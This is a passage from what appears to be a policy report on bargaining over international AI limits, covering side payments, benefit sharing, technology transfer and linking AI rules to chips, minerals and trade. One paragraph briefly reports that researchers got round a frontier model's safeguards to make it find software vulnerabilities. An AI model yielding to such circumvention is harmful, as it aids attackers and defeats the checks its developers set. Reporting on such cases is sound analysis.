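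B and C may also disagree over who should pay A, because either could afford to do so alone. If C pays A 2.5, C keeps 1.5 and B keeps its full 3. If B pays the 2.5, B keeps only 0.5 and C keeps 4. Each therefore has a reason to claim it can't pay and wait for the other. If both wait, A refuses and they get nothing. C could break the deadlock by promising 2 on condition that B pays 1, because B would then have to choose between gaining 2 and gaining nothing. With forty beneficiaries, a fixed scale of contributions would probably be easier than forty conditional promises.

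A must also believe that it will be paid. It gives up its lead at once, while the payments may take years. If A thinks there is a 60% chance of receiving the promised 3, the offer is worth only 1.8 to it, and it refuses. It needs to think the chance is more than two-thirds. B and C, in turn, worry that A will take the money and start building again. Paying in instalments after each period of compliance reduces what either side can lose, but it protects A less well if A can't recover its lead after the payments stop.

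### What earlier payments bought

The North Pacific fur seal convention of 1911 is an early case where paying states to accept limits worked. Canadian and Japanese crews hunted seals at sea, where they killed nursing females and lost many of the animals they shot. Hunters on the breeding islands could pick out surplus young males, but most of those islands belonged to the United States and Russia. A ban on hunting at sea would save the herds but leave Canada and Japan with almost no skins.

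The United States agreed to give Japan and Canada 15% each of the skins taken on its islands every year, and Russia did the same. Japan gave the other three parties 10% each of the much smaller harvest on its own island. Washington also advanced $200,000 each to Japan and to Britain, which had signed for Canada. The herd on the American islands grew from a few hundred thousand at most to well over a million by 1940. Japan then gave notice to leave, claiming that the seals were damaging its fisheries, and the convention lapsed in 1941. A new agreement in 1957 brought back a similar division of the skins.

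The payment came out of the extra value that the ban created, so Canada and Japan gained as the herd recovered. They would also have lost their share if they had resumed hunting seals at sea. Few limits on AI would produce a benefit as easy to count and divide as sealskins.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first, because substitutes would cost them money and richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the parties set up a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund began with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

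Rich countries contribute to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund according to the UN's scale of assessments, which settles most disagreements over who pays. A committee with equal numbers from developed and developing countries approves the spending. In 1999 it promised China $150 million to close its production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), in annual instalments that depended on verified cuts. Donors have provided more than $4 billion since 1991, and the world has phased out about 99% of the banned substances. The payments were not the only cause, since the protocol also restricted trade with states that hadn't joined.

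The sums were small because industry had developed substitutes that did nearly the same job. Nobody can use the same method to calculate the incremental cost of not building a frontier model, because a state would be giving up profits and military advantages from a system that doesn't exist yet.

The Agreed Framework of 1994 had a worse result. North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium reactors and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. In return, the United States promised to arrange two power reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the reactors' estimated cost of $4.6 billion. The United States spent about $400 million, mainly on the oil.

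International inspectors confirmed that the freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. However, Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the signing and funded the oil reluctantly, so some deliveries came late. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Two months later, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

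The payments to North Korea bought eight years without new plutonium, which was valuable. But the largest payment, the replacement reactors, was badly timed, because North Korea had to freeze its existing reactors immediately and wait at least nine years for the new ones. Each government could also point to the other's failures when it stopped complying, and people still disagree about which side was more to blame.

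### What states could offer in an AI deal

For AI, the best-developed work on payments concerns what the leading states could give to others. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to speed up other countries' access to the economic and social benefits of AI. It divides these efforts into sharing the resources needed to develop AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money that AI earns. Some supporters want benefit sharing to promote development or national independence. Others want to use it to get states to join safety agreements, by making access conditional on compliance.

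The table separates six kinds of payment. Model weights are the numbers a developer gets by training a model, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer.

| Form of payment | Who could pay | Can the payer withdraw it? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Any rich state | Later instalments only | Not directly, but it can buy chips |
| Compute | States with data centres or chip suppliers | Remote use, within hours; delivered chips, hardly at all | Yes, if the recipient can train its own models |
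| Access to models on the developer's servers | States with strong developers | Within hours | Somewhat; the developer can filter and monitor use |
| Model weights | States with strong developers | No | Yes; the recipient can remove safeguards and make copies |
| Share in future profits | States with strong developers, through tax or company shares | Yes, unless an independent body holds the shares | Very little |
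| Seats in decisions | The leader or a joint institution | Yes, by ignoring the other members or leaving | Little, unless members learn technical secrets |

The benefits a state can most depend on are often the most dangerous to give. A state that holds a model's weights no longer has to trust the giver, but the giver can't do anything if the state misuses them. If the state instead uses the model through the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access to stop misuse, but the state has to trust that it won't be cut off for other reasons. States could also offer an older model, a specialised medical model, or compute that only runs approved systems. These are safer because they are less powerful, but that also makes them less valuable to a state that wants frontier capabilities.

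Basic digital infrastructure does well on both counts, because a government can't easily take back a power line or an internet cable, and nobody learns to build a weapon from either. Dennis and colleagues suggest that willing donors could start with such infrastructure and with AI applications for development. This aid could matter a great deal to a poor country but very little to the United Arab Emirates.

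A share of profits gives the recipient an interest in the success of the companies it is supposed to help restrain. A state that receives 5% of a developer's profits gains when the developer sells more, so it may become less keen on tests that delay releases. Profit sharing is useful for reassuring a follower that fears being left with nothing, but it is a poor way to compensate a state that must enforce the agreement.

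A government that fears domination may value a seat in decisions more than money. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed several proposals for a joint laboratory or consortium, in which states would pool resources and researchers. A seat with a veto over new training runs transfers power, so the leading state will resist giving it. The leading state gives up little power by offering an advisory seat, but such a seat also gives the member little protection.

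An offer also has to improve on what the recipient could get anyway. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already on sale in most countries when Dennis and colleagues wrote, so a promise of ordinary access would have added little. They also warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones. Access is useful in an agreement because the provider can cut off a state that breaks the safety rules, but the provider could make the same threat in a dispute about fishing or voting at the UN. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that existing inequalities and the rivalry between the United States and China already shape who benefits from AI.

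Most of these payments would help bring in states that use AI or are trying to catch up. They would do much less to persuade State A in the example, which already has the best models and plenty of compute. B and C would have to compensate A mainly with cash or with something outside AI.

### How quickly access can end

In June 2026 the American government showed how easily it could cut off promised access. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The statement mentions no exception for allies.

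Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government was reacting to a report describing how Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a large financial interest in the dispute, and its own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

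The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, while foreign partners in the Mythos programme had to wait for further talks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, confirmed the change.

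A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It may not be the only case. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

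This broke no treaty, because Washington had not promised the models to any foreign government. Older Claude models stayed available, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. Still, foreign users had not caused the interruption and had no way to end it. A state that had accepted a limit on its own AI in exchange for access would have remained bound by the limit while it had no access.

That state could ask for terms that make an interruption less harmful. They might require the payer to give thirty days' notice except in an emergency, require it to provide an equivalent model, or suspend the recipient's own duties until access returned. Suspending those duties would give the payer the best reason to restore access quickly. A government that believed it faced a security emergency might ignore all three terms, so a sensible recipient would value promised access below its market price.

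### Sharing technology with a follower

In the three-state example, the follower pays the leader. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study the reverse, a deal in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries with it in return. The title refers to the nuclear bargain, in which states that gave up nuclear weapons could get help with civilian nuclear energy. Stafford and Trager's deal limits only the follower, so it might interest a leader that rejects every limit on itself.

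The leader could offer cash, but a follower has good reason to distrust the offer. In a made-up example, the follower starts 18 months behind and has no realistic chance of winning if it falls more than 24 months behind. If the follower stops developing the technology, it falls another six months behind every year.

| Years after the deal | Gap if the leader pays cash | Gap if the leader shares technology |
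|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 18 months |
| 1 | 24 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 30 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 36 months | 18 months |

By the second year the leader could stop paying, because the follower could no longer threaten to catch up. A follower that expects this refuses the cash at the start. In the last column, the leader shares enough each year to make up for the six months the follower would otherwise lose. If the sharing stops, the follower can go back to racing from where it was. The leader keeps its promise because it wants to prevent that, so no court or outside power has to enforce it.

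Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for coming first are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from the follower, so it has no reason to share anything. A follower that is very close has a good chance of winning outright, and it may value the prize more than the leader's other discoveries. The leader would also worry that one more transfer might put the follower ahead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly warns that states' incentives to sign may be sensitive to the gap between the leading state and the next.

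Governments may disagree about which side of these limits they are on. President Trump has described the United States as far ahead of China, and a leader who believes that has little reason to share technology. If the gap is much smaller, that leader could reject a deal that would have worked. The bargain can hold even if neither side monitors the other perfectly, which would be a considerable advantage for an AI agreement.

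The leader and follower could also build up the exchange in steps. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025) models a principal who wants an expert to train a novice who will later compete with the expert, when neither the principal nor the expert can make a binding promise. The best arrangement begins with a large free transfer of knowledge, after which the expert teaches a little at a time and the principal pays for each lesson as soon as it verifies the training. If the parties are somewhat impatient, the novice never learns everything. This fits the history of China's car industry, where foreign manufacturers passed on technology through joint ventures with local companies. In AI, a third state such as C might act as the principal and compensate the leader for each transfer.

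The hardest part of the proposal is deciding what the leader should share. Whatever it shares must help the follower enough to preserve the follower's threat to race, so it could also help the follower cheat. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that critics make this complaint about the nuclear bargain, saying that help with peaceful nuclear technology led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built.

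Trager also gives an example of a safer transfer. During the Cold War, the United States developed locks that prevent unauthorised arming of a nuclear weapon and shared the technology with the Soviet Union. Sharing methods for keeping AI systems under control might be a modern equivalent. It would make both countries safer but do little to help a follower keep up, so it couldn't replace the more sensitive transfers in Stafford and Trager's bargain.

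### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

States might find it easier to agree on sharing the rewards of AI while they are unsure who will get them. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100. If the winner keeps everything, both cut corners on safety, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If the winner must give the loser 30, both take more care, and the risk falls to 10%.

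| A state's chance of winning (invented) | Expected value if the winner keeps all | Expected value if the winner gives up 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 45 |
| 90% | 72 | 59.4 |
| 10% | 8 | 30.6 |

Two evenly matched states would both sign. A state with a 90% chance of winning would refuse, even though the deal would still raise the combined value from 80 to 90. With these numbers, a state signs only if it thinks its chance of winning is below about 61%. Agreement becomes harder as one side pulls ahead, because the eventual loser has less to offer even as its need for a deal grows.

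The example assumes that sharing the prize makes the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines the reasoning behind that assumption for companies. A windfall clause is a promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. The paper starts from a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A competitor that chooses less safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Its temptation to cut safety depends partly on how bad it considers losing compared with a disaster, so guaranteeing the loser a share reduces that temptation by making losing less bad.

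Armstrong and his co-authors also varied whether competitors in their model knew nobody's ability, only their own, or everyone's. The race was more dangerous when competitors knew more. This gives states a second reason to agree early, though it also suggests that proposals for governments to publish more about their AI systems could add to the danger.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to estimate how much the winner's prize speeds up a modelled race between three laboratories. The laboratories race partly to win the prize and partly because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates for everyone. Removing the prize while each still counts only its own share closes more than 90% of the gap between the racing speed and the speed they would choose together. Removing it after making each laboratory count the whole danger closes only 39% of that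 gap. The average over the two orders is 65% in this version of the model and 44% in one where the laboratories are less likely to go at full speed.

The prize therefore matters in this model, but its estimated effect depends heavily on the assumptions. States would also care about security, which a share of commercial revenue can't replace. The same paper finds that open-source release would bring the laboratories' incentives closer to coordination if every discovery reached all of them at once. Open release removes the advantage of being first, but it also makes dangerous discoveries available to others.

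A state that promises early on to share its gains from AI may still be tempted to keep everything if it wins. States could make the promise harder to break by placing company shares with an independent trustee before the winner is known. A government that controlled the company could still seize its profits or change the tax law, so the trustee would protect better against ordinary bad faith than against a state that had become overwhelmingly powerful.

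### Whether payments reward threats to race

Payments may also encourage states to start frontier AI programmes so that others will pay them to stop. Suppose a fourth state, D, has no serious plans to build frontier AI but sees A receive 3 for stopping. If D could create a convincing programme for 1 and be paid 3 to stop it, it would gain 2, and the paying states might soon receive similar offers from others.

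Under the Kyoto Protocol's carbon market, for example, factories could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits could be worth more than the refrigerant, and some plants appear to have produced extra gas to earn credits for destroying it. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

The Montreal Protocol's fund did not pay to convert factory capacity that companies installed after 25 July 1995, so nobody could build a new plant and then claim money to replace it. An AI fund could similarly pay only for restraint on data centres that existed on a given date. It would need a reliable record of each state's compute on that date, and governments hoping for payment would have an incentive to inflate their figures.

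State D would also find it expensive to fake a frontier programme, because a convincing one needs large numbers of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and scarce researchers. The objection applies more strongly to states that already have a capable industry, such as France or the United Arab Emirates, which could expand it for commercial reasons and then demand payment for stopping.

Critics of the Agreed Framework called it a reward for blackmail, since North Korea had threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the year before. The threat did bring the offer, but refusing to pay would probably have left the plutonium programme running, or led to a war that American officials expected to be terrible. A government deciding whether to pay has to compare the payment with what will happen without it, and consider which other states are watching. In the original example, A's lead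 is real and it is not bluffing when it refuses. If B and C refuse on principle to pay A, the three states lose a joint gain of 5.

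## Linking AI limits to chips, trade and market access

States B and C may be unwilling to pay State A to slow down but willing to give it something it wants in another field. Diplomats call this issue linkage. The states settle two or more matters in one package, so that a state's gain on one offsets its loss on another.

### How a second issue can create a deal

The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett explained the logic of linking issues in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). A deal can benefit a group of states overall and still fail because one of them gains too little. Cash could correct that, but governments seldom pay each other openly for concessions. Adding a second issue that favours the disappointed state can compensate it instead.

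Suppose the second issue in the three-state example is a guarantee of supplies. C promises to keep selling equipment to A for ten years, even in a crisis, and B promises the same for the refined minerals that chip factories use. A gains security, while B and C each give up a way to pressure A.

| State (invented) | Capability limit | Supply guarantee | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +4 | +2 |
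| B | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| C | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| Total | +5 | +1 | +6 |

A rejects the capability limit alone, and B and C reject the guarantee alone, but all three accept the two as a package. The package produces a total gain of 6, compared with 5 for the limit and a cash payment, because A gains 4 from the guarantee while B and C together lose only 3.

Adding the columns is correct only if settling one issue doesn't change the value of the other, which may not be true here. If A's developers train smaller models under the limit, they will need fewer machines, and the guarantee might be worth only 1.5 to A. The package would then be worth −0.5 to A, and A would refuse it.

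Linkage also makes the promises depend on each other after the states have signed. C can suspend supplies if A exceeds the limit, which gives A a reason to comply. But a dispute about minerals could also end a safety rule even if nobody had broken it.

### How a second issue can destroy a deal

James Sebenius, who had served on the American delegation to the law of the sea conference, showed in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding an issue can prevent a deal as well as make one possible. Suppose states A and B would each gain 1 from exchanging incident notices. A then insists that B also lift its controls on mineral exports. Lifting them would give A 3 more but take 2 from B. A would gain 4 from the whole package but B would lose 1, so B refuses and neither state gets the notices. If A dropped the demand, both would gain from a deal again.

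The law of the sea convention had a similar problem. The United States wanted its navy to pass freely through straits, and the convention gave it that right. But the package also included rules on seabed mining, and President Reagan's government rejected the whole treaty because of them. In March 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the navigation rules anyway, which it could do because most other states already accepted them. Linkage therefore works poorly when a state can get the parts of a package it wants without signing.

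Each added issue also brings in domestic groups that may oppose the deal. A testing rule mainly concerns AI companies, but a package of testing, tariffs and minerals also concerns farmers, mining companies and several more ministries. Some of these groups will support the deal because they gain from it, so adding issues can either grow or shrink a government's win-set, the range of agreements it could get approved at home.

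### Offers and threats

Now suppose B and C offer A nothing and instead threaten to stop supplying it unless it accepts the limit. If losing those supplies would leave A 5 worse off, A accepts, because the limit leaves it only 2 worse off. A still ends up worse off than before the talks, whereas the package with the guarantee left it 2 better off. It will therefore look for other suppliers from the day it signs and may leave the agreement once it finds them.

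The guarantee also costs B and C money if A agrees, while the threat costs them money only if A refuses and they have to carry it out. If cutting off A would cost C 3 in lost sales, A may doubt that C would do it.

The political scientist Paul Poast tested whether linking trade concessions to an alliance made agreement more likely in *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), a study of European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Earlier researchers had mostly studied signed treaties, which alone can't show whether an offer improved the odds of agreement, so Poast also included negotiations that failed. He matched talks in which a state offered trade concessions with otherwise similar talks in which nobody did, and found that the offers substantially increased the chance of an alliance.

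Matching can only adjust for differences that historians have recorded. Governments may have offered trade mainly when they already expected to succeed, which would make the offers look more effective than they were. Would-be allies also usually share an enemy, while the United States and China would be limiting each other. Poast's result is therefore better evidence that trade concessions could help middle powers build a coalition than that they could bring the United States and China into a treaty.

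The Montreal Protocol combined its fund for developing countries with the threat of trade restrictions on states that stayed outside the treaty. From 1990 its parties banned imports of the restricted chemicals from those states, and in 1993 they banned exports to them too. They also stopped importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. An outside state could escape the restrictions by proving that it kept to the same limits. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and household appliances, joined in 1992.

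The economist Scott Barrett argues that the restrictions were essential to the treaty's success. Each new party shrank the market open to states outside the treaty, giving them more reason to join. The threat was also credible, because banning foreign chemicals protected the parties' own manufacturers from cheaper competition. However, the parties rarely had to carry out the threat, and the fund and the new substitutes also encouraged states to join, so nobody can measure the restrictions' separate effect with much confidence.

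### What states could link to an AI limit

Bennett School (2026), describing a research project at Cambridge, notes that middle powers have different sources of bargaining power because they occupy different parts of the AI supply chain. The same is true of the United States and China.

| What a state could link | Who controls it | As an offer | As a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | United States | More or faster licences | Refusal |
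| Chip-making machines and memory | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Guaranteed deliveries | Delayed deliveries |
| Rented computing power | Host states, and the United States through its chip rules | Permission to rent | Loss of access |
| Refined minerals | China, above all | Long-term export licences | Slow or refused licences |
| Tariffs | Every large importer | Lower rates | Higher rates |
| Market access | EU, India and other large markets | Acceptance of another state's safety tests | Ban on untested models |

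*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists semiconductor export controls as the existing international effort to control the inputs to AI. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all restrict what China can buy. The paper also suggests, more speculatively, that access to frontier systems could encourage states to join an agreement.

These links differ in how easily a state can reverse them. A government can raise a tariff again within days, but it can't take back chips it has already let a rival import. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that go into magnets and chip-making equipment. It can slow export licences for them without announcing anything, so it can adjust the pressure flexibly, and other states would find it hard to check a promise to stop.

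Rented computing power became a serious source of leverage in November 2026. American rules had for years restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but had not clearly prevented them from renting the same chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there served customers in China.

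The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, released a rule on 16 November to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another listed country more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

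At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s would need roughly a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese developer could therefore rent enough chips in one place to train a modest model, but not one near the frontier. It could also rent from several unconnected data centres, although the rule counts linked data centres together.

The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre already owns, if it later starts serving such customers. BIS maintains that renting to them has been illegal since 2023. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations. A foreign government considering an American promise about chips would have noticed how much BIS's interpretation had changed.

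Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are going to American companies that meet reporting requirements. A licence depends on who owns the customer and where the chips are going. The Vanguard USA reports that Washington could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. This threat links trade to help with American export controls rather than to AI safety.

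The same system could support a frontier AI agreement. A state could come off the list of five by accepting testing and inspections, and go back on it if it broke the terms. Malaysia might value removal from the list more than cash, since its data centres depend on the chips. The United States has not proposed such an exchange.

### Making market access depend on safety

Robert Trager and his co-authors proposed the most developed form of conditional trade in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It has four steps.

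1. States create an International AI Organisation, which sets safety standards.
2. The organisation checks whether each state enforces them and certifies the whole jurisdiction, not individual companies.
3. Certified states refuse imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to them.
4. A state must apply these trade restrictions itself to keep its certificate.

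The fourth step copies the way the Montreal Protocol reinforced itself, with each new member making it more expensive to stay outside. Certifying jurisdictions also gives a government a reason to police its least careful developer, because that developer's behaviour could cause every exporter in the country to lose its markets.

Scholefield and colleagues link the proposal to research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms. This finding only partly supports the proposal, since trade treaties may succeed because governments and companies already want trade. Attaching trade penalties to an unpopular safety rule would not make anyone want the rule.

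Customs officers would also struggle to apply it. They can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical, but they cannot tell by inspecting a car whether an untested model helped to design it. In 1993 the Montreal parties decided that it was not feasible to ban products that were made with the restricted chemicals but did not contain them. Restrictions on chips or on access to models would be much easier to enforce than restrictions on everything AI has helped to make.

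Trager's plan would also be better at extending a US-China agreement to other states than at producing one. Scholefield and colleagues observe that if the leading states adopted such a scheme, other states would have a strong incentive to sign. If the United States did not join, members would have to block the American AI products that their companies use every day, and several would probably refuse.

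Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would start without the United States and China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their October 2026 commentary, in which they propose that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants. They also want a coordinated agenda for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

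Combining markets matters because most of these countries would have little influence alone. An AI policy adviser told BetaKit that if Canadian prime minister Mark Carney announced that he wanted to pause AI development, "nothing would happen" (*AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*).

### Whether developers would comply or withdraw

A developer will accept a condition if access to the market is worth more than the cost of complying. Suppose it earns 30 a year in the coalition's markets. Testing costs 2, and holding back a new model worldwide for three months until the tests are finished costs another 20.

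| Developer's choice (invented) | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Test first and delay release everywhere | 22 |
| Release elsewhere at once, and in the coalition after three months of tests | 9.5 |
| Leave the coalition's markets | 30 |

The developer will choose the second option if the coalition tests only the models sold in its own markets. The coalition then gets the developer's models three months late, while everyone else uses them untested. The coalition's users are somewhat safer, but a system that escapes from a laboratory in California or helps an attacker abroad can still harm them.

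To influence releases elsewhere, the coalition would have to bar a company from selling anything in the coalition's markets unless it tests all its frontier models before releasing them anywhere. This would remove the second option, and the developer would delay release everywhere, because that would cost it 22, while leaving the coalition's markets would cost it 30. If India alone set this condition and its market were worth 4, the developer would leave India.

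Companies have usually complied with the rules of large markets, though sometimes late. In March 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. That May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act, but within two days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024, however, Meta withheld a new model from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment, but released it elsewhere.

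These cases involved privacy rules and paperwork, which cost companies much less than a worldwide delay would, so they are weak evidence that companies would accept the stricter condition. A developer of open-weight models that earns nothing from a market would also lose little if that market closed, and users there could still download its models. Conditions on market access would therefore put more pressure on American companies that charge for their models than on Chinese ones that give theirs away.

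The American government might treat that as an attack on its industry, and it can also use trade and chip exports as leverage. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and Canada cancelled the tax within days. Two months later he threatened countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies with new tariffs and limits on chip exports. A coalition that depends on American chips would have to expect the same response to a testing rule.

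Brookings recommends that joint efforts by middle powers stay modest and aim to preserve their choices and bargaining power. That advice suits states that could not yet withstand a dispute with the United States. But a condition on market access loses much of its effect once members have shown that they will drop it under pressure, so they would do better to begin with a rule cheap enough for companies to accept, such as tests for models sold in their own markets. They should also agree in advance how to help a member that the United States singles out.

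### The US–China talks

The United States and China have already exchanged concessions on separate issues, although not for limits on AI. In July 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip with reduced capability. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. Other officials justified the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

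A second exchange followed that autumn. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to any business in which they owned at least a 50% stake. In October China announced broad new controls on rare earths. After the two presidents met in South Korea, both governments agreed to suspend their new measures for a year, and the White House listed the two suspensions in the same fact sheet. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) gives 10 November 2026 as the end of the American suspension.

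Each side had therefore withdrawn a threat in return for the other doing the same. This was linkage, but it mostly restored the situation of a few months earlier. It also rewarded both governments for introducing new controls they could later give up.

AI risk became part of the agenda in 2026. According to The Straits Times, the presidents' meetings before Shenzhen had produced a framework for US$30 billion of tariff reductions, an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027 and better communication on AI risks. None of the published accounts describes any of these as agreed in exchange for another.

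Events in November also make a hidden exchange unlikely. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026), compiled from news reports, says that the new American chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce, and Chinese rare earth shipments remained far below their earlier level. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said China now fulfils its promises step by step, which keeps something in reserve in case Washington gets tougher.

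The public record shows the two governments trading concessions on chips, minerals and tariffs while also holding talks on AI risk. They have little need to link notices of AI incidents to anything else, since both gain from them. Keeping the notices separate also protects them, because if they depended on the trade truce, a dispute over soybeans could close the channel just when tension made it most useful.

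A capability limit is different because the leader would want something in return. The United States could in principle put together a deal covering both AI limits and chip controls. WilmerHale reports that BIS described the November rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI dialogue with China, so his department has a large say in both the talks and the chip controls. There is no sign that it has offered to trade concessions in one for concessions in the other.

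### The San Francisco Declaration

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to make technology supply chains more secure. *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (Evertiq, 2026) reported that the EU, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had joined the group by June. According to *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026), Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected in November to sign the declaration a week after the others.

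Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration. The signatories agree to protect sensitive technologies from theft and illicit transfer, and to protect infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and data networks. They plan five working groups on subjects including supply chains and AI adoption in key sectors. The declaration sets no tests for AI models and no limits on what developers may build.

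The document's preamble refers to "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but no state promises a set number of chips or a licence in return for a particular duty. Singapore signed on 15 November and was listed the next day among the five countries that need licences for advanced chips, so signing did not bring it easier access that week. The members may still have private understandings, or may make such exchanges later in the working groups.

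The declaration could nevertheless affect a frontier AI agreement by committing suppliers to cooperation they could otherwise have offered in exchange for limits on AI. In the three-state example, B and C got A to accept the capability limit by adding a supply guarantee worth 4 to A. If they had already given A the guarantee for some other reason, A would refuse the limit, because it would keep the 4 either way and the limit alone is worth −2 to it. The San Francisco text is far weaker than a guarantee, but it moves Japan and South Korea towards cooperating with the United States on supplies without requiring any restraint on AI.

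Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed the September call for control of frontier AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the call's supporters as middle powers. The three countries could raise testing in the Pax Silica working groups, where the United States wants their cooperation. The United States could reply that safety should be discussed elsewhere, and the Pax Silica declaration gives them no right to insist.

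Forethought, a research group, discusses a bargain that would suit the suppliers better. They would keep supplying the United States with chips in return for continued access to its frontier AI. But the United States might end that access once its AI had made it powerful enough to manage without the suppliers. The bargain also sets no limits on AI, so it would share the benefits of the race without making the race safer.

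Chatham House also warns that countries aligned with one AI power lose access to technologies and markets controlled by its rival. VOA (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded to the declaration by opposing closed and exclusive groupings. The State Department said when it launched Pax Silica that the group wasn't meant to isolate any country. But if China sees supplier cooperation as an attempt to hold it back, it will be less willing to accept those suppliers as neutral overseers of a compute limit.

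### Trading away a control that protects the lead

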